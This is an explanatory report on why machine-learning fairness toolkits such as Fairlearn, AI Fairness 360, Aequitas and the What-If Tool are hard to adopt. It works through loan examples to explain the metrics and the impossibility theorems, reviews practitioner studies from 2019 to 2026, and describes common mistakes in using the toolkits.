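# Why fairness toolkits and machine-learning fairness interventions are hard to adopt in organisations

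## Fairness metrics, toolkits and the work they have to fit into

Machine-learning fairness is the study of how predictive software treats different groups of people and what its makers can do when that treatment is unjust. A machine-learning system finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The results can differ by race, sex, age or nationality, which researchers call sensitive attributes, even when nobody intends it. This can happen, for instance, when the records reflect earlier discrimination or contain few examples of a minority.

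Researchers and technology companies have responded with fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how a system treats different groups or how well it performs for them. They have also published fairness toolkits, which are software packages that compute these metrics and often include methods for reducing the differences. Metrics, toolkits, checklists and formal assessments are all fairness interventions, a loose term for any step people take to make a system fairer. Practitioners, who would have to take these steps, are anyone whose job is to build, manage, test or govern a machine-learning system, including data scientists, product managers, designers and compliance staff.

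### How an organisation builds a machine-learning product

When a lender wants software to screen loan applications, a product manager, usually together with the business side, frames the problem by deciding what the software should predict (say, whether an applicant will repay within three years) and what decision the prediction will inform. This step is easy to overlook. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) had practitioners do a small version of it. Participants received records of Portuguese secondary-school students and had to build a model to help teachers allocate tutoring. Before training the model, they had to turn "needs tutoring" into something it could predict from grades and family background.

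Data engineers then gather the records, and data scientists clean them and train the model. The model gives each applicant a score, and someone sets the score above which the lender approves. The team tests the model on records it held back from training, mostly for accuracy. It often also tries the model on a small share of live customers to measure the effect on revenue or defaults. Legal, compliance or risk staff may review the result. A manager approves the release, engineers put the model into service, and someone monitors it and retrains it when its predictions get worse. In a small company, two people may do all of this. A public agency may buy the model from a vendor and handle only the framing and the approval.

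Many software teams work in cycles of a few weeks and have quarterly business targets, so they have to weigh time for fairness checks against their other tasks. These checks also tend to come late, because data scientists can compute most fairness metrics only once they have a model to test. By then, other people have decided what the model predicts and which data it is trained on. Practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues wanted toolkits that would fit into their existing pipeline (the programs that take data from raw records to a working model) and that they could learn quickly, because they had little time at work.

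### Three metrics and one loan example

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay it. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members who truly have the outcome the model predicts, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

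| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Non-repayers approved | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 32 of 100 = 32% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 32 = 50% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, here for approval. The false positive rate looks only at people whom the model should not have selected, and gives the share whom it selected anyway. The false discovery rate starts from the other end: among the people whom the model did select, it gives the share who turned out to be mistakes. The last two sound alike and are easy to mix up, but they divide by different things. (A "positive" is simply a person the model picks out. In a loan model that is good news for the person. In a fraud model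 it means an investigation, and a false positive is an innocent claimant under suspicion.)

Whether this model is fair depends on the metric. Its false positive rate is the same for both groups, but its selection rate favours group A. It also serves group B badly by the false discovery rate, because half of the loans to that group go wrong, which costs the lender money and leaves 16 people with debts they cannot pay.

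The metrics also need different data, which is easy to miss in an invented example. Selection rates require only the decisions and each applicant's group. To calculate the false discovery rate, the lender must wait to see which approved applicants fail to repay. The false positive rate is harder still, because it divides by all non-repayers, including applicants the lender rejected, and the lender never finds out whether they would have repaid.

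### Why the metrics clash

To close the gaps, the lender could first equalise selection rates by approving 50 people from group B as well. But only 20 people in group B would repay, so at least 30 of the 50 loans would fail. The false discovery rate in group B would be at least 60%, against 20% in group A.

Or the lender might aim for a false discovery rate of 20% in both groups while still approving 80% of repayers in each. In group B, that means approving 16 repayers and 4 non-repayers. The false positive rate there falls to 5%, against 20% in group A, and the selection rate falls to 20%. The lender would need a better model for group B to achieve this, since raising the threshold alone would turn away repayers too.

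Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives the equation behind these failures. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FDR its false discovery rate, and TPR the share of its repayers whom the model approves. Then, slightly rearranged:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

The first factor, the ratio of repayers to non-repayers, is 1 in group A (50 to 50) and 0.25 in group B (20 to 80). If the false discovery rate and the share of repayers approved are the same in both groups, group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's. The lender can instead equalise the false discovery rate and the false positive rate, but only by approving repayers from group B at four times the rate of repayers from group A. No model that approves some repayers and some non-repayers in each group can equalise all three rates.

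A more general result comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their theorem concerns scores rather than decisions, though it covers yes/no decisions as a special case. It takes three conditions that all sound like fairness:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in either group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% really do have the outcome.
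- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that no scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The loan example illustrates the proof. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of repayers, which is 50 in group A and 20 in group B. Let x be the average score of non-repayers and y the average score of repayers. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, so 50x + 50y = 50 and 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every non-repayer scores zero and every repayer scores one, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have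 many solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that predictions can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as software.

The exceptions are narrow. A cautious model that approved 80% of repayers and no non-repayers would have a false positive rate and a false discovery rate of zero in both groups, which is consistent with Chouldechova's equation. It would still violate calibration, which also covers the people the lender refuses, because 10 of the 60 refused in group A would have repaid, compared with only 4 of the 84 in group B. A perfect model would satisfy all three of the theorem's conditions, but it would approve 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so anyone who thinks fairness means equal selection rates would object to it.

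A dispute of this kind had already arisen over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's claim is about false positive rates, while Northpointe's is, in effect, about false discovery rates. Chouldechova found support for both claims in the same data, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. Chouldechova also showed that, with base rates so different, a tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both groups must have error rates that differ between them in some way.

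So somebody has to decide which differences matter most for a given product, and be ready to defend the choice to people who would have chosen otherwise. The workflow above doesn't make clear who that is. The data scientist has the numbers, but the choice is partly legal and partly financial.

### What the toolkits do, and which of them are still alive

Four of the best-known toolkits (Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and the What-If Tool) appeared in 2018. All four are free and open source.

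Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft Research and is now a community project, computes metrics for each group and includes algorithms for reducing the differences. The *Fairlearn* page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, names two targets: allocation harms, where a system withholds opportunities or resources, and quality-of-service harms, where it works less well for some people than for others. The page also warns that many fairness metrics cannot all be satisfied at once and that metrics do not capture matters such as due process. For this reason, the code comes with learning materials, which Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fairlearn*. The project is still actively developed; piwheels' *fairlearn* page lists releases up to version 0.14.0 in June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* covers 0.15.0, which is in development.

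IBM staff in India and the United States built AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) as a summer project, according to IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. It is the broadest of the four toolkits, and Deng and colleagues count more than 70 metrics and nine correction algorithms in it. IBM conceded at the launch that users might find it confusing to choose among these, and published guidance to help. It also advises using the toolkit only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined sensitive attributes, which excludes much of what companies build. AIF360 moved to an open-source foundation in September 2020 (LF AI, 2020).

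Work on AIF360 has nearly stopped since then. The latest release, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and PyPI listed nothing newer in October 2026. In about autumn 2025, the *aif360* page on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, showed 210 open issues and only two code changes in the previous year. The installation notes cover Python 3.8 to 3.11, although newer versions are in common use, and warn that AIF360 may conflict with other software on the same machine. A team with a working pipeline may therefore have to resolve compatibility problems before it can compute any metrics.

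Aequitas comes from the group Data Science for Social Good and is aimed at policymakers as well as programmers. The user supplies a table with the model's score, the true outcome and at least one sensitive attribute for each person. Aequitas then reports several rates for each group, including the three in the loan example, and PyPI's *Aequitas* page gives their formulas. The toolkit started as an auditing tool, and version 1.0.0 added correction methods. Snyk's *aequitas* page dates that version to January 2024, and it was still the latest in May 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *aequitas* page shows little activity by about autumn 2025.

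Google designed the What-If Tool to reach people who do not program. Google Research's launch post, *The What-If Tool*, describes a visual tool that lets users change a person's data and see how the prediction changes, or compare a model's performance across groups. The tool is now effectively unmaintained. Its last release came out in October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, and PyPI had no later one in November 2026.

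*Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) counted 62 fairness projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found 20 under active maintenance. AIF360 and Aequitas each have more than 20,000 downloads a month, according to Ecosyste.ms. But automated systems constantly reinstall packages, so these counts are weak evidence that anybody is checking a product for fairness.

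### Three places to intervene

When a metric shows a gap, a team can change the data (preprocessing), the training (inprocessing) or the outputs (postprocessing). Mim uses these standard names, and Aequitas contains a clear example of each.

Its prevalence sampling method drops or duplicates training records until the groups have the same share of positive outcomes, so that the model no longer learns from a sample in which group B mostly fails to repay. A related method keeps every record and gives some of them more weight. During training, FairGBM builds a model from many small decision trees, as a common commercial method does, but under a constraint that limits the difference between groups. The group threshold method sets a separate cut-off score for each group after training, without changing the model, so that, for example, every group has a false positive rate of 10%.

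Each method requires a certain kind of access. An organisation that bought its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it cannot use resampling or constrained training. Separate cut-offs work on a bought model, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. The theorem still applies to all of these methods, so a team that equalises false positive rates is choosing to let some other metric differ.

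### The question of adoption

Poor maintenance and thin documentation explain only part of the difficulty. Fairlearn is up to date, yet people still have trouble using it, and Deng and colleagues chose it and AIF360 for their study because earlier research had rated the two among the most useful and best documented. Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Bita*, looked at fairness-testing tools more widely and blamed thin documentation, broken dependencies, a need for machine-learning expertise that many software testers lack, a poor fit with everyday workflows and pressure to deliver. They were introducing a chatbot meant to fix several of these problems, so they had some interest in identifying problems that better software could solve.

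Fairness toolkits are hard to put to use even though they are free and come with instructions. They may fit practitioners' work badly, in which case better design would help. Organisations may not reward fairness work, in which case even an excellent toolkit would go unused. Or fairness may involve more than a tool can measure, in which case practitioners would still face a hard decision however good the software became.

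## What industry practitioners have reported from 2019 to 2025

Researchers were slow to ask the intended users of fairness toolkits what they needed. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, knew of only one earlier investigation, by Veale and colleagues, which covered the public sector. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then ran an anonymous survey with 267 respondents. The teams made products such as image captioning, web search, chatbots, speech recognition and tutoring software.

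In the main round of interviews, the researchers went through each stage of a team's work, from collecting data to fixing a finished product. They asked interviewees to recall a time when fairness had come up, then asked what they would have wanted to know from an all-knowing oracle at that moment. The oracle question was meant to get people to name problems even if they thought nobody could solve them.

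Holstein and colleagues found interviewees by contacting teams whose products had appeared in news stories about unfair software, and by asking acquaintances at other companies to pass the invitation on. Many people declined, often for fear that their company's name would reach the press. The researchers acknowledge that those who did talk may have been unusually keen to improve fairness, and many were doing the work on their own time. This bias matters less for findings about the difficulties they faced, since less keen colleagues would presumably get stuck too, but their use of a tool is poor evidence that their colleagues use it.

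### What product teams asked for

Most research at the time treated the training data as fixed and looked for algorithms that would make the resulting model fairer, but the teams usually thought it was better to change the data. An engineer working on automated essay scoring, for example, needed high-scoring essays by African American students, and the data contained very few. Paying people to mark every available essay to find more would have cost too much, so the engineer wanted to know which schools to collect from. A toolkit's resampling method could only have duplicated the few essays the team already had. Other teams wanted to know how much extra data they needed. One developer of image-captioning software said the team's guesses were often wrong, and that it could take two weeks to find out.

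Teams also worried about their blind spots. A toolkit compares the groups that the user specifies, so it can't help a team that hasn't thought of the right ones. One technical director pointed out that for software that assesses writing, the important distinction might be whether the writer is a native speaker, rather than the writer's ethnicity or gender. Another team learned from customers that its image captioner recognised celebrities from some countries much better than those from others. Adding more pictures was hard because nobody on the team knew what the missing celebrities looked like. One software engineer said "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online", and several interviewees said that they tended to learn of serious problems from complaints or bad press.

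Third, practitioners asked for ways to audit products that do more than sort people into categories. Researchers had concentrated on cases such as hiring, face recognition and predicting reoffending, where auditors can count decisions or errors and compare groups. A chatbot can do harm over a whole conversation even when no single reply looks wrong. One interviewee wanted to simulate many conversations and search them for risky patterns.

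Even obvious fairness problems may be hard to fix. When an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men, the search team experimented with changing the results. User studies then showed that many people disliked the idea of the company manipulating results, because they saw image search as an objective view of society. A captioning team had more success with a system that labelled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", without changing the model.

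Holstein and colleagues used the survey to check how common these experiences were. They asked most questions only of respondents whose earlier answers made those questions relevant, so the last column of the table is important.

| Response | Share of those asked | Share of the 267 who were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Team considers fairness when collecting and selecting data | 58% | 65% |
| Team has found possible fairness problems in its products | 49% | 63% |
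| Help in identifying relevant groups would be very useful | 62% | 80% |
| Tools for pooling knowledge between teams would be very useful | 67% | 71% |
| Tools for auditing without individuals' demographic data would be very useful | 70% | 69% |
| Team has fairness metrics | 23% | 26% |
| Team runs automated fairness tests | 20% | 26% |

("Very useful" here includes "extremely useful", and the last two rows count people who called the statement at least "very" accurate.)

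The three rows about wanted tools are weak evidence of what people would use, because it is easy to call a hypothetical tool useful and the researchers had drawn the answer options from what interviewees told them. The answers about current practice are more informative, and they are discouraging. Only 21% of respondents said that their team prioritised fairness a lot or a great deal, while 36% said not at all. Among those whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that there might be some. The 23% who had fairness metrics amount to about 16 people.

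The survey also supports what interviewees said about data. Of the 21% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Respondents also worried about the consequences of fixes, and 71% wanted help predicting how a fix might spoil the product for users. Some teams had blocked particular outputs as a quick fix and found that this harmed certain groups.

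### Signs of progress since 2019

Seven years later, there is far more research of this kind. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI work, which is what companies call work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims.

The reviewers began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer-science databases by keyword, looked through the first 300 results of each query in several others, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that reported interviews, surveys, workshops or similar research with people in industry. This excluded studies that covered only government staff, and case studies of a system without human participants.

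In their review, Deng and colleagues report marked changes in toolkit use and fairness testing. Before 2022, researchers consistently found that practitioners knew little about toolkits such as Fairlearn, AIF360 and the What-If Tool. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using toolkits in their daily work and adapting them to their needs. Many participants in the early studies had never tested for fairness, and those who had were often responding to a public incident or acting on their own initiative. In later studies, many participants describe established procedures for fairness testing at their companies.

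The reported growth in toolkit use is encouraging, but the evidence for it is thin. The review by Deng and colleagues cites only five early and five later studies, and their participants are quite different. Participants in the early studies include practitioners at small organisations and people working on telepsychiatry in India. The later studies include one of AI ethics auditing by Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) and one of fairness specialists by Smith and colleagues (2025). Auditors and specialists are more likely than other practitioners to use an auditing toolkit in any year. The growth is also surprising because the What-If Tool had its last release in 2021. Perhaps people moved to Fairlearn or to tools that their companies had built, but the comparison is not enough to establish this.

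According to the review, Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Because the participants were the same both times, a different choice of interviewees cannot explain the result. But the shift was in awareness, and people can become more aware of fairness without measuring it.

Oldfield (2024) repeated the 2019 survey in *Technical challenges and perception does AI have a PR issue?* The share of respondents who gave fairness high priority rose from 21% to 45%, and the share who gave it no priority fell from 36% to 10%. Deng and colleagues cite this survey as evidence that awareness has grown.

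The 45% figure is weak evidence. Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people and received 21 responses, so 45% is about nine people. Half of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas the 2019 survey had reached many more people at very large companies. Some of the other changes are hard to believe. The share who wanted help predicting the side effects of a fix fell from 71% to 11%, and it seems more likely that the two surveys reached different sorts of people than that the problem had gone away. Although the paper appeared in 2024, Oldfield describes the survey as a 2021 study, so it cannot show any change since 2023.

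Oldfield concluded that very little had changed since 2019, while allowing that the figures might reflect a general move towards prioritising fairness. Only half of the respondents with some control over data considered fairness when collecting it, compared with 58% in the original survey. Asked why they prioritised fairness, 68% of respondents mentioned legal requirements and 58% a possible public-relations disaster. Oldfield took these to be the main motives, though 95% also wanted to improve their products and 60% felt an ethical responsibility.

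### Wider use, low priority

The review by Deng and colleagues also offers much evidence that the old obstacles remain. More than 120 of the 161 papers it covers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than developing and releasing products. Practitioners describe having too few staff and having to squeeze evaluations into a product team's schedule. Managers often resist when the work would cost money or delay a launch. More than 100 papers report that the available interventions are too general to apply to a particular product.

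These counts include any paper that mentions the problem, however briefly, and researchers who ask people about their difficulties will usually hear about some. The counts also cover all responsible AI work, so they don't measure how companies treat fairness in particular. Still, complaints about priority continue from the earliest papers to those of 2025, including the years when companies were creating specialist jobs and adopting toolkits.

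Use of fairness toolkits can grow while fairness remains a low priority. A company can hire one fairness specialist, who installs Fairlearn, and still set launch dates as before. The review describes something close to this in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Organisations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise.

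The complaint that interventions are too general covers several problems. In a survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, cited in the review, Bughin (2024) found that companies struggled to apply the guidelines of large technology firms, which did not correspond to particular stages of development. Toolkits mostly evaluate a model's predictions and offer little help with labelling data, exploring it or choosing features, which is much the same gap that product teams described in 2019. People who build chatbots still want ways to assess whole conversations, and people in healthcare want tools that take account of clinical guidelines.

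Only 19 of the 161 papers propose interventions for a specific application, industry or stage of development. Many more tools could be tailored in this way, but the complaints about staff and schedules suggest that many teams would lack the time to use them.

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what practitioners say about their own work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and two were controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why somebody gave up on a toolkit, but they don't reliably show how often people use one or whether its results ever changed a product. Employees may also describe the company's official procedure rather than what they actually do.

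As in 2019, the volunteers may not be typical. If they have a strong interest in fairness, they would make toolkits look more popular than they are. Their reports of obstacles are more credible, although people who have spent years arguing for fairness may be quicker to see neglect.

Most samples are Western, and only nine papers included participants from Asia. This matters because law and workplace culture seem to affect what people regard as their responsibility. European practitioners, for example, often traced their awareness to EU regulation. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) covers a much wider range of countries, with 26 interviewees across 23 of them, but roughly one person per country is too few to compare countries.

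All nine reviewers had published papers that met their own criteria, and Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach worked on both the 2019 study and the review. Deng led one of the five studies on each side of the toolkit comparison. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, where Fairlearn began. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the reviewers are frank about how much remains undone. But a count by people with none of their own papers in the review would be useful.

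### Why start-ups fare worse

Start-ups have more trouble finding support for responsible AI work than large technology companies do, according to the review by Deng and colleagues. Most early research took place at large companies or universities, so it is a poor guide to the situation at start-ups. To address this gap, Hopkins and Booth (2021) conducted 17 interviews, 12 of them at start-ups, for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Most interviewees worried about releasing a biased model, but none said they had an effective way to evaluate fairness.

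Much of this is due to cost. Retraining a model on new data can make it worse in unpredictable ways, and large companies often deal with this by training several versions and keeping the best. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs could not afford to do so, so it put off adding new, more varied data until users' requirements made it necessary. This kept the product stable but could also prolong any bias. A shopping company recommended products only from a small set of familiar brands. Its staff had considered promoting a wider range, but cleaning up the other brands' records would have cost too much. Many interviewees also found it hard to hire people with machine-learning skills.

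A failed experiment is also a bigger danger to a small firm than to a large company, because a start-up may run out of money. However, Hopkins and Booth found that individuals at smaller organisations generally had more power to make decisions. Lack of authority, a common complaint in large companies, was less of a problem for them than lack of resources.

Investors and customers also put pressure on start-ups. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage start-ups in the United States for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. One entrepreneur had used varied training data so that the company's model would work for more kinds of people. This made the model's accuracy look worse than that of competitors who used more uniform data.

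Suppose a medical model is right for 95% of patients from a well-represented group and 85% of everyone else. A company that tests it only on the first group can advertise 95% accuracy, while one that tests it on equal numbers of both must report 90%. The second company has been more honest and has learned where its product is weak, but an investor who compares the two figures will prefer the first company.

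According to the entrepreneurs, many investors did not look much further than the accuracy figure. One said that accuracy had to be at least 90%, and that the company would change the measure if necessary. For example, it might count the model as correct when the right answer was among its top five guesses instead of its top three. People saw a figure in the nineties and did not ask what it measured. Two other entrepreneurs had presented the scientific merits of their products to investors, who dismissed the products as science projects or high-school projects.

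Outside pressure can also promote fairness. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) cites a survey by Bessen and colleagues in which 58% of start-ups less than ten years old had adopted a set of AI principles. Adopting principles is easy and does not mean that a company tests its models, but some companies had also discarded training data or turned down business because of their principles. Start-ups were more likely to do this if they shared data with large technology firms or had experience of privacy regulation.

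## Data scientists try out fairness toolkits

Interviews about past work tend to miss how practitioners misuse a toolkit, because people can't easily report mistakes they didn't notice making. Some researchers have instead given practitioners a task and a toolkit and watched what they did. The main studies of this kind appeared between 2021 and 2023, when the growth in toolkit use that the 2026 review describes had barely begun. Toolkits were still new to many people then, though some of the mistakes had little to do with that.

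### Two studies with a task and a toolkit

In a 2022 study, Deng and colleagues asked 11 industry practitioners to think aloud while they learned to use a toolkit and applied it to the Portuguese school data. They then ran an anonymous survey to see how far the observations held for other people. Thinking aloud lets a researcher notice skipped steps that participants would be unlikely to mention in a later interview. With only 11 participants, the counts show that a mistake is easy to make but are weak evidence of how common it is.

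Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners a model to build and had them describe their steps aloud. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AIF360 and had an hour to work out whether a hospital could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. The other ten, who had no practical experience of fairness work, first did the hospital task without a toolkit. They then took a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360 and used that toolkit for a similar task, predicting whether people would make heavy or light use of medical services. The researchers supplied ready-made code to save time, so the study examines participants' choices rather than their programming.

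The tutorial seemed to make a clear difference to the ten newcomers. They did not readily consider fairness in the first task, but in the second they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and thought about remedies.

The toolkit may not have produced all of these benefits. The interviewers asked pointed questions, and one newcomer said that the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. A comparison group that did both tasks without a tutorial would have helped to separate the effect of the toolkit from that of the discussion, but the study had none. The participants were also unpaid volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn about the subject.

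### Deleting the sensitive attribute

In the study by Deng and colleagues, nine participants regarded the sex column as sensitive, and seven of them dropped or ignored such columns. None checked whether other columns could stand in for the ones left out.

The loan example shows why that check is important. Of the 100 applicants from group A, 50 would repay, and of the 100 from group B, 20 would. Suppose 80 people in group A live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, while 20 people in group B live in the north and 80 in the south. Suppose also that people within each group are equally likely to repay wherever they live, so half of group A and a fifth of group B would repay in both places.

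The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on neighbourhood alone. In the north, 40 people from group A and 4 from group B would repay, which is 44 out of 100. In the south, 10 from group A and 16 from group B would, which is 26 out of 100. The model therefore gives northerners a higher score, and a lender with money for 100 loans approves everybody in the north.

| | Group A | Group B |
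|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved (live in the north) | 80 | 20 |
| Repayers refused (live in the south) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 20 = 80% |

The model was never given anyone's group, yet it approves group A at four times the rate of group B and rejects most of the people in group B who would have repaid. Neighbourhood is a proxy, meaning that it predicts repayment here only because it indicates which group a person belongs to.

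Deleting the group reduced the disparity in this example, because a model given the group would have approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B. But real records contain many proxies, such as school, first name, occupation and shopping habits, and each one can make it easier to predict the attribute the lender deleted.

A simple check is to try to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining columns. In the example, guessing "group A" for every northerner and "group B" for every southerner is right for 160 of the 200 people, or 80%, compared with 50% for blind guessing.

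Deleting the column from every copy of the data also makes it impossible to measure the result, because a toolkit cannot compare groups without data on which group each person belongs to. A team can withhold the attribute from the model and keep it for testing, if the law allows the team to hold it. One newcomer in the study by Balayn and colleagues understood the point about proxies only after an interviewer raised it, which suggests that the idea is easy to understand once somebody mentions it.

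### Running every metric

Toolkits make it as easy to compute thirty metrics as one. In the study by Balayn and colleagues, 12 of the 30 practitioners ran all the metrics the toolkit offered without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the task. They then declared the model satisfactory if certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. These 12 included six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 with the most.

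The loan model from the first section looks fair by its false positive rate and unfair by its false discovery rate, so two people could use the toolkit correctly and report opposite results. When base rates differ between groups, practitioners who run enough metrics will usually find one that makes the model look fair and another that makes it look unfair.

A team under pressure to launch could pick the metric that makes its model look fairest, and an outsider who saw only that metric couldn't tell. Balayn and colleagues don't report anyone doing this. One safeguard is to choose the metric and write down the reasons before seeing any results, then publish the other metrics as well.

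In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues had 20 machine-learning practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, then surveyed and interviewed them. The toolkits had a very large influence on the decisions, although the researchers thought the way they presented fairness results needed much improvement. This influence helps only if the user has chosen a suitable metric. Toolkits may well have less influence on decisions at work, because nobody in the simulation had a launch date to meet or a manager to persuade.

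### Changing the task to suit the toolkit

A regression model predicts a number, such as a grade, while a classification model sorts people into categories, such as pass and fail. Many of the best-known fairness metrics, including all three in the loan example, are for yes/no decisions. In the study by Deng and colleagues, five of seven practitioners with a regression problem turned it into a classification problem to suit the toolkit.

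This can be harmless if the decision really is yes or no. But suppose a school has only a few tutoring places and wants to give them to the students with the lowest predicted grades. The model predicts grades correctly for group A, but its predictions for group B are always two marks too high. If a student from each group is heading for a 5, the model predicts 5 for the student in group A and 7 for the student in group B.

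The practitioner now converts the grades to pass and fail, with a pass mark of 10, and runs the fairness metrics. The model correctly labels both students "needs tutoring", so the metrics count both predictions as correct. The error shows up only for students in group B who would really get 8 or 9, because the model predicts that they will pass. If few students are in that range, the toolkit will report a small gap or none. The school then ranks students by predicted grade, and the student from group A gets the last tutoring place.

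It would be better to compare the average error in the predicted grade for each group, which would reveal the two marks immediately. This takes no advanced mathematics, but the practitioner has to think about the school's decision before the toolkit's functions.

Copying code from the toolkit's examples, as many participants in the study did, has a similar effect. This is normal programming practice and a sensible way to learn, but the copied code includes someone else's choice of groups, metric and acceptable gap. Those choices may suit the example's lending data but not a school's data.

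### What better documentation could fix

Some of these mistakes are partly due to the software. Lee and Singh used a focus group, interviews and a survey to compare six open-source toolkits with what practitioners needed, partly to find out whether the toolkits were fit for commercial use (Lee, 2021, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*). They found compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, weak documentation and support, and a lack of methods for more complex algorithms, according to Thirunahari's summary in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*. Toolkit makers can fix all of these. The comparison dates from 2021, so individual toolkits may have changed, but it is still a useful guide to the kinds of problem they can have.

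But a toolkit can supply only part of what a practitioner needs to avoid the three mistakes.

| Mistake | What a toolkit could supply | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the sensitive attribute | A warning about proxies and a quick test for them | Whether a proxy, such as neighbourhood, has a legitimate bearing on the decision |
| Running every metric | Plain definitions, and examples in which metrics disagree | Which errors do most harm to the people concerned |
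| Changing the task | Worked examples of regression and ranking | What the school or hospital will do with the prediction |

The last column needs people who know the domain. In the medical task, low use of services might mean that a person is healthy, or that the person is ill and can't afford a doctor. These cases look the same in the data and can't be distinguished with a fairness metric. Yet Balayn and colleagues found that most participants, apart from some with long experience of machine learning, did not describe making much effort to reach people who might know. Many who admitted that they lacked the knowledge to deal with a harm did nothing about it.

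Warnings may not help much either. Fairlearn already contained some, and Balayn and colleagues observed that practitioners did not always seem to heed them. The researchers suggest adding pop-up warnings and attention checks, or offering training before people use a toolkit. These might work for beginners, but people often dismiss pop-ups without reading them.

### An experiment on data, reminders and advice

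Documentation helps only if people follow it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were students or graduates on a university bootcamp, and almost a third of these had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. Another 60 were freelancers. The engineers predicted people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application, then applied their models to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The experiment did not involve a fairness toolkit, but the researchers assigned the engineers to conditions at random, so it addresses a question that the toolkit studies can't answer.

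The first group of engineers received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people. Employers' records often have this flaw, because they show job performance only for people the employer hired. The second group received representative data. The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder as the third, plus a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Within each group, the researchers also varied the financial or other rewards for good performance.

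Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of this benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with better data spent more hours on their models and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues explain that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good, so people are more willing to do it. They report the effect of incentives only in combination with better data, so the experiment doesn't show that incentives would help a team with poor data.

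The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. If several people have a true score of 250, a model that predicts 230 for all of them is biased, while one that predicts anything from 220 to 280 may be right on average and still be unreliable. People who received the reminder may have worked more carefully without finding out what was wrong with the sample.

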